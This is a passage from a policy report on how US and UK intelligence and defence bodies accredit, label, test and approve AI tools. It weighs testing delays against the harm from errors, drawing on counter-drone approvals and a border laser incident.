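NGA, the imagery intelligence agency, has the best-documented American scheme for approving intelligence models. It launched the scheme as a pilot in September 2024 for models that analyse imagery and other location data (NGA, 2024). Accreditors evaluate how developers built and tested a model and how robust those procedures are. The agency also began training developers and users, and it asks them to sign a pledge to use AI responsibly.

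Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the aim was for everyone to have the same standards on "distinction" (telling combatants from civilians), accuracy, precision and location errors (GovCIO Media, *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*). Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, one for its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence organisation. He promised a fast, repeatable process, unlike "an onerous authority-to-operate".

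Accrediting two models in over eight months is slow, though NGA also had to write the criteria in that time, so later models may go faster. The bigger weakness is that Whitworth didn't give the pass mark, the error rates or the number of models rejected. NGA also accredited a model that it uses itself. This accreditation is evidence that the developers followed a sound method, but an analyst who wants to use the model on images of a snow-covered port still needs its results for snow and ports.

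Rules for the other agencies are more general. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* sets policy for AI that the agencies develop, buy or use. The Federation of American Scientists dates the original to 17 January 2025 in its archive. While officials were writing it, ODNI's AI chief, John Beieler, told The Washington Times (2024) that it would call for robust testing, good documentation and monitoring of models after deployment.

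A separate law requires testing standards that match the risk of each use. The copy at congress.wiki lists machine translation and object recognition among the uses the standards must cover. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, agencies also need audit documents and a way to track linked systems when a model changes. Tracking linked systems matters for the brigade report because a new translation model could change the input to an unchanged summary model.

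Agencies apply these standards in different ways. An internal board at the FBI reviews the risk of each of the bureau's 139 AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. The Defense Intelligence Agency is preparing its chatbot, ChatDIA, to work with AI agents, and its AI chief says the tradecraft for how agents should interact needs more work. If one agent searches and another summarises, the second may treat the first one's guess as a source.

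Hughes and colleagues found that by 2024 Britain had detailed policies for AI in its intelligence agencies but no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation across government. They recommend a central scheme to check that a model is robust, secure and transparent, while each organisation decides whether it suits a particular problem. This division seems right, because a model that translates Russian well may be poor at Dari, and the people who use it for Dari are best placed to find out.

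### Machine-written reports and their labels

In 2025 American agencies began letting AI produce some reports rather than only help with them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency started labelling products that no person had touched "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know when a product was made this way so they could ask further questions.

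The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. This is much more useful than a general warning, because a machine that only distributes an analyst's finding adds little doubt about it. Software fills in the label automatically. NGA would not release the template, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes an error rate or the conditions in which the model works.

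In 2025, the CIA used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's account of Ellis's speech. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, saying that no human was involved. Neither article says what the report was about, who read it or how anyone checked it. The subject matters because using AI to forecast a coup would be a much larger step than using it to list the previous day's ship movements.

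Ellis also said that AI would not do analysts' thinking for them. But analysts who start from a model's draft judgment may never form their own, so they should write down a rough answer before seeing the model's. Similarly, image reviewers could judge a picture before the yellow box appears.

CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is a fair argument against waiting for perfection, but the CIA needs to measure its errors to correct its course, and Ellis gave no figures for them.

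### Telling decision-makers about AI

Reports that people and machines produce together are harder to label than those a machine produces alone. The same report may have involved a spelling tool, a translation model and a model that suggested the main judgment. The American directive does not mention AI, but it already requires analysts to describe the methods behind their judgments. That requirement arguably covers the two models but not the spelling tool.

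Participants in the CETaS research generally thought a final report rarely needed to say more than that AI had been used. Hughes and colleagues warn that technical detail can overload readers, or lead them to give the tool more weight than other sources. They ask for official guidance on when to mention AI. A workable rule would be to disclose AI use whenever removing the AI output would change the judgment, its likelihood or the confidence in it.

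The researchers also tested how sixteen senior British officials reacted to made-up results from an imaginary AI classifier in an exercise about election security. The officials examined the AI evidence much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had found the cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They would investigate based on the AI evidence alone, but not take high-stakes action.

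This caution is reassuring, but the sixteen participants may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching. The exercise also took place before most officials had used language models for long. The researchers expect people to demand less assurance as AI becomes familiar, which could happen even if the models become no more accurate.

Participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who had it led the discussion, and one participant said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a report in plain language, with a technical annex for those who want it, and short expert briefings before major decisions. For the brigade, the first page of a report to a minister might read: "The brigade will probably move on Thursday. Our confidence is low because the evidence comes secondhand from one driver.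 We used machine translation, and a linguist has checked the key sentence."

### What agencies have measured

NGA has published more figures than most agencies. All those in the table come from Whitworth.

| Task | Published time saving | Published change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Making a map | From about two months to 20 minutes | None |
| Preparing data on ports | 90% | None |
| Processing maritime safety messages | About 65% | 35% fewer data-entry errors |
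| Running image models | 80% less delay in a year | None |

The size of the speedup in mapmaking depends on how it is measured. The time to make a single map fell from two months to 20 minutes, which is more than 4,000 times faster. But Whitworth also said that 7,500 maps would once have taken seven and a half years and now took about seven and a half weeks. NGA's output therefore rose from 1,000 maps a year to about 1,000 a week, a 52-fold increase. That is still a very large gain, and a map is easier to check than a forecast.

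The only error figure is a 35 per cent fall in data-entry errors, given without a baseline. NGA's maritime staff handle 1,100 automated messages a day, and the fall could mean a drop from 20 errors a day to 13 or from 200 to 130.

Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best way to judge the year's progress in image analysis was by how quickly the models ran. Speed is easy to measure and publish, but a model can run 80 per cent faster and still mislabel as many objects as before. In the same interview, he said he wanted several overlapping sources to support any positive identification, which suggests that he did not think a fast model was enough.

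There is even less evidence for written analysis. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 Deloitte estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, but Deloitte made that projection before agencies had today's language models. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including some on data processing and translation, but the number of projects is not evidence that analysts produced reports faster or more accurately.

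### What insiders can check

Outside researchers cannot examine the brigade report, because publishing it might expose the intercept. They also cannot see the prompts, the sources or the reports that turned out to be wrong. Agencies can therefore publish how much time they saved and keep the error rate secret, sometimes for good reasons.

People inside the agencies can check much more than outsiders can. Under the American directive, ODNI runs periodic reviews across the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. An analyst who believes a report is biased can complain within the agency, and then to an independent, confidential ombuds at ODNI. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can generally read classified records.

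Such reviews can find failures, though sometimes very late. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that it would retract or substantially revise 19 reports after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds from the previous decade. It said the 19 reports had failed to meet its standards and were not independent of politics. The CIA did not blame AI in the announcement, and a board appointed by the president is not a neutral judge of political bias. But if reviewers need years to examine hundreds of reports, they will struggle with the many more that AI can help produce.

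An inspector could start by checking the main judgments in a random sample of 100 AI-assisted reports against their sources. If six reports misstated their sources, the true rate of such errors would probably be between 2 and 13 per cent, and the agency could publish that range without naming any of the reports' subjects. The inspector can only make these checks if the agency has kept the original messages, the prompts, the model version and the analyst's changes.

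An inspector could check calibration by comparing analysts' past judgments with what happened. Many judgments can never be clearly marked right or wrong, and some warnings prevent the event they predict. If a commander responds to a warning by moving troops to the border and the enemy brigade then stays where it is, the analyst may have been right, so the inspector has to leave that case out of the count.

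## When checking costs speed and when it preserves it

A month of extra tests leaves soldiers without a new tool for a month. But if a force skips the tests and the tool makes a serious mistake, dealing with the consequences can take longer than the tests would have. American efforts to stop small drones provide evidence of both kinds of delay.

### Forces left without useful tools

American officials told Congress they detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*. Drones have also repeatedly flown over military bases. Yet in January 2026 a large percentage of American bases had no operational approval to use counter-drone systems, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect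 DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). These bases could still defend themselves against a hostile act, but a drone flight that only takes photographs may not count as one.

The inspectors found more than 20 policy documents on the subject, some of which contradicted each other. The Pentagon's policy office and the armed services kept different lists of the sites that qualified for protection. A 2020 memorandum required officials to buy a system, field it and test it in an operational setting before they could apply for approval to use it, so a base could spend the money and still not get permission.

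This is good evidence that procedure can leave forces unprotected, but most of these obstacles were not tests. Reconciling the two lists would not remove any information about whether a jammer works. The operational test is a real check, and the problem was mainly that each base had to pay for it before anyone would consider the base's application.

Delay also gives an enemy time to adapt. A detector tested for a year against last year's drones may face different ones when it reaches a unit. Annett (2026), a researcher at the National Defense University, argues more broadly in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that the tempo of AI-based action brings more advantage than the slower development of international norms, but offers no measurements of that advantage. Hegseth makes the claim more bluntly in his January AI strategy, which Courtney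 quotes: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

That may be true of a tool that orders spare parts, but it is much less likely of a weapon that fires near airliners. Enemy adaptation is also a better argument for short, repeated tests than for no tests, because a force that doesn't test its detector will not know when the enemy has found a way around it.

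### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memorandum as a way to enforce the work of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation.

Suppose an Army base wants a jammer that the Air Force has already tested. Under the memo, Army officials must use the Air Force's evidence where it covers the same configuration and use. They may not repeat the weapons safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. The legal review should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the base finishes the longer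 paperwork.

An official who refuses must sign a written explanation, which goes to the task force. If nobody answers within 30 days, the base notifies the defence secretary's office. The memo also orders a single security approval process, to cut the time needed to get an authority to operate from months to days or weeks. ExecutiveGov reports that passive sensors, which are not weapons, will not need an extensive legal review.

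Most of this seems sensible because it removes duplicated work and unexplained silence without telling anyone to skip a performance test. According to the department's release, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the shorter security approval is only for "tested and validated systems". The release also says the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, including those under the law that the inspector general examined. So the memo may get equipment to bases faster without fixing the confusing applications for permission to use it.

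Refusing a request takes more work than approving it. Officials must explain a refusal, but published summaries of the memo mention no duty to explain an approval. Busy officials may therefore approve doubtful requests, just as target reviewers may approve doubtful targets when only a rejection needs a written reason. The department could correct this by requiring every approval to list what remains untested.

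Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. It removes references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent reports no change to the time limits or the interim approvals.

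The corrected memo tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The phrase could mislead, because some refusals are right. If an official turns down a jammer that would interfere with an airport's landing system, the record should show the accident the refusal may have prevented as well as the drone the base could not stop.

### A laser used before its safety review

In February 2026, officials used a counter-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, before the Federal Aviation Administration had finished its safety review. The laser is not mainly an AI system, but this is one of the few public cases where outsiders can compare the time the review would have taken with the disruption that followed when officials didn't wait for it.

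The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that the agencies had planned several meetings about safety, but defence officials wanted to move faster. Customs and Border Protection fired an anti-drone laser borrowed from the Pentagon at a party balloon, which its officers had mistaken for a cartel drone. The FAA then ordered the airspace over El Paso closed for ten days, but lifted the order after about eight hours. Airlines cancelled more than a dozen flights, and NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that medical evacuation flights had to divert to a city 45 miles away.

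Later that month, soldiers used the laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection, and the FAA closed more airspace. The Pentagon and the FAA then arranged laser tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). On 10 April the FAA announced that the laser did not endanger passenger aircraft.

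Testing the laser first might have delayed it by about five weeks, the time from the test weekend to the announcement. Instead, the agencies argued for two months and closed airspace twice. This supports the argument that skipping a check can lose more time than it saves. However, Demirjian reports in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* that the agencies had argued for months about whether the military needed the FAA's permission at all. Without the closures, the tests might have taken much longer to arrange. Demirjian also reports that some lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had pressured the FAA to approve the laser.

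The tests also covered the laser's safety, not the misidentification behind the two mistakes. Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026) gives their two main conclusions: an automatic cut-off reliably stops the laser from firing in unsafe conditions, and the beam could not do catastrophic damage to an airliner even if the cut-off failed. Testers had fired the laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767. Neither conclusion is about whether a crew can tell a cartel drone from a balloon or a friendly drone, so a force can complete a safety review properly and still repeat the original error.

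In September, military officials told CBS News that the laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, and that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75 per cent over the same period (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). The cartels may have moved their flights elsewhere, so the laser may not explain the whole fall. If it explains much of the fall, each week without the laser allowed drone flights that it could have prevented. But Ryan (2026), in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, counts the same 11 drones from when the system became operational, which suggests that it entered regular service more than four months after the FAA cleared it. The safety review would then account for only a small part of the wait.

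### Whether distrust or failure slows adoption

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has identified how it fails, and then bypass it. This is plausible, but they give no data, and there is little other evidence. The operators in Somalia disconnected Maven because it was useless to them, and the war-college officers were rating imaginary systems.

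An army could test the claim fairly cheaply. It could give 20 units the same tool, send ten of them a one-page summary of the tool's test results, and compare how often each group used the tool and how many of the tool's errors each group caught. Measuring use alone would be misleading, because the West Point cadets gave more weight to advice labelled "extensively tested" even when it was no more accurate.

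There is better evidence that errors halt operations or force rework, including the airspace closures in Texas and the retraining of Maven's models after they failed in Ukraine.

Courtney says one drawback of the present system is that operators reject programmes after poor testing, but names none that ended this way. The best-known failures did not end their programmes. Patriot stayed in service after its crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Pentagon ordered that Maven be made a permanent programme in the month after the Minab strike. A small programme with few supporters may be easier to cancel, but fear of cancellation probably gives a large one little reason to test carefully.

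### A rule for comparing delay with harm

The counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. They can do this roughly with a simple rule. More testing is worth its delay when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *n* × *H* > *b* × *t*

Here *p*₀ is the probability that one use fails without the extra testing, and *p*₁ is the probability after it. The tool will be used *n* times before a new version replaces it, and each failure does harm *H*. The benefit of having the tool for a day is *b*, and the delay is *t* days. Harm and benefit must be in the same unit.

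Testing lowers the probability of failure only if somebody uses the results to fix the tool or restrict its use. The rule slightly favours early fielding because it leaves out the mistakes the untested tool would make during the *t* days.

The numbers below are invented. One tool orders spare parts for army vehicles, and the other recommends targets to a staff that approves each strike.

| Input | Spare-parts tool | Targeting tool |
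|---|---|---|
| Failures without more testing (*p*₀) | 2% of orders | 2% of strikes |
| Failures after testing (*p*₁) | 1% of orders | 1% of strikes |
| Uses (*n*) | 50,000 orders | 1,000 strikes |
| Harm per failure (*H*) | 4 staff hours | 5 deaths |
| Benefit per day (*b*) | 100 staff hours | 1 life saved |
| Delay (*t*) | 30 days | 20 days |
| **Harm that testing prevents** | **2,000 hours** | **50 deaths** |
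| **Benefit lost to delay** | **3,000 hours** | **20 lives** |

The army should field the spare-parts tool now. It can count the orders and time the staff, so the most uncertain input is the harm from a wrong order. Four hours is about right if a clerk just returns the part. But if one wrong order in 20 leaves a vehicle out of action and causes 60 hours of harm, the average rises to 6.8 hours. Testing would then prevent 3,400 hours of harm, and the army should test first. Because the decision changes when the average harm reaches six hours, a week spent tracing what happened after past mistakes would be more useful than a better estimate of the tool's accuracy.

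The targeting staff should test first, even though they cannot know *p*₀ before the test. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the tool has a serious hidden fault. If 11 per cent of strikes would be wrong with the fault and 1 per cent without it, the average is the 2 per cent in the table. If the chance of a fault could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, testing prevents between 25 and 100 deaths, which is more than the 20 lives lost to delay.

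In this case, whether to test first depends on the tool's benefit per day. In peacetime that benefit is close to zero, so waiting for tests loses almost nothing. If an enemy is firing missiles at cities and the tool would save three lives a day by finding launchers sooner, a 20-day delay would lose 60 lives, and the staff should field it at once. If it would save fewer than 2.5 lives a day, they should test it first. Commanders have little evidence for such an estimate, because nobody has published how much AI changed the outcome of the strikes on Iran.

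The rule counts every death equally and does not account for who bears the risk, and a commander might not accept that. A favourable sum also does not excuse an attacker from the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

### Saving time without dropping a check

A force can often shorten the delay or limit early use instead of choosing between a full test and none.

| Method | What it speeds up | What it leaves unchecked | Where anyone has tried it |
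|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance tiers by consequence | Approval of low-risk tools | Tools that staff later put to riskier uses | Courtney's version is only a proposal |
| Checks before a crisis | Decisions during the crisis | Anything that has changed since | Advance planning for urgent targets |
| Provisional approval with limited use | Fielding | Uses outside the limit | Counter-drone memo |
| Testing inside exercises | Feedback from users | A real enemy's behaviour | Task Force 59, NGC2 |
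| Monitoring with a fallback | Fielding and updates | Errors before the alarm, and errors nobody records | NGC2 |
| Automatic regression tests | Model updates | New tasks and new kinds of error | Some software updates; little public evidence for military language models |

Courtney proposes three assurance tiers. A chatbot for office work would go through automatic security scans and performance benchmarks in 72 hours. If one service had already certified a logistics or intelligence analysis tool, the next service would give it a 15-day review. Autonomous weapons and targeting software would need a complete assurance case (a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for particular uses).

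However, a tool can change tiers without any change to its code. An analyst might use a summarising tool from the 15-day tier to prepare a target folder, where an invented fact could contribute to a strike. The tier should therefore depend on how the software is used. Courtney admits that he has not estimated the cost and that the board in charge could become a bottleneck. He suggests returning its powers to the services if it misses its deadlines in its first 18 months.

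**Checks before a crisis** are often the least burdensome, because *b* is low in peacetime. The counter-drone task force is to keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that a base under threat doesn't have to start from nothing. After the laser tests, the FAA (2026) said the government would include the same assessment method "from the start" for other systems used in the United States. Earlier checks still need updating before use, as the Minab record shows.

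Provisional approval works best when a small share of uses brings most of the benefit. Suppose the targeting staff in the example make ten strikes a day. During the 20 days of tests, they use the tool only against missile launchers, which account for a tenth of the strikes and 80 per cent of the lives saved. The delay then loses four lives instead of 20. If 2 per cent of the 20 early strikes are wrong and each error kills five people, the expected toll from errors is two deaths. The total expected loss is six lives, compared with 20 under a full delay, and the staff still finish the test before they use the tool more widely.

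An interim approval needs an end date and a named official who will stop use of the tool if the remaining evidence does not arrive. Otherwise the approval may become permanent because units have grown used to the tool. Counter-drone lasers will be a useful case. In October the Pentagon chose four directed-energy weapons as the first to field and test at American bases under a pilot programme (Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). In November, federal agencies agreed to act against unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

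Exercises let testers and users work at the same time. Task Force 59, which the US Navy set up in the Middle East in 2021, put commercial unmanned boats to sea with AI that looked for unusual activity. Courtney says its exercises dramatically shortened the time between finding a need and trying a solution, but gives no error rates. The boats were also built for a maritime mission, so an army could learn little from the results about how the same software would perform on land.

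Monitoring can catch changes that no earlier test covered, but it takes time. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs a day, its error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, and staff check 50 outputs a day. In a week they would expect to find about ten errors instead of three or four, which is enough to be fairly sure that something is wrong. By then the tool has made about 140 more errors than usual, which is tolerable if it is used for spare parts but not if it is used for strikes.

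The laser's cut-off works much faster, because it checks each shot beforehand. An executive of AV, the manufacturer, said on the company's blog that the laser will not fire if it is pointing at a protected zone, has no proper lock on a target or fails any other automatic check. This kind of fallback adds almost nothing to decision time, but it stops only the errors that its designers anticipated, and the laser could still get a proper lock on a balloon.

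Regression tests compare old and new versions of a model automatically. Once testers have written the questions, a computer can run them overnight. The time saved matters because frequent updates reduce *n*. If a new version replaces the spare-parts tool after four months instead of a year, 30 days of testing prevents only about 670 hours of harm, while the delay still loses 3,000 hours. A one-day test loses 100 hours. But the questions cover only failures that somebody has thought of, so people still need to explore new versions and add questions about the failures they find.

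### Faster security approval with full performance tests

The provisional security approval that Kane and Chaudhry propose need not weaken performance tests, because the two checks use different evidence and separate teams can do them at the same time.

Suppose security approval takes 90 days and performance tests take 40. Running them at the same time instead of one after the other cuts the total from 130 days to 90. If continuous monitoring lets officials finish the initial security review in 15 days, the total falls to 40 days with no performance tests cut. The security team must tell the testers if it changes the model or its settings, because some tests would then need repeating.

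At that point the performance tests become the slowest step, and managers will want to shorten them, just as they want to shorten target vetting once software has sped up the search for targets. More testers and reusable test data would save time safely. Calling a system "tested and validated" after a supplier's demonstration would also save time, but the shorter security approval would rest on evidence nobody had gathered.

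Courtney warns that if the two teams work too separately, neither may test the model on images that an enemy has designed to deceive it. He would require performance testing to include such attacks. For a launcher detector, the security team could supply the deceptive images and the performance testers could measure how many launchers the detector then missed, while the official reviewed the rest of the security file.
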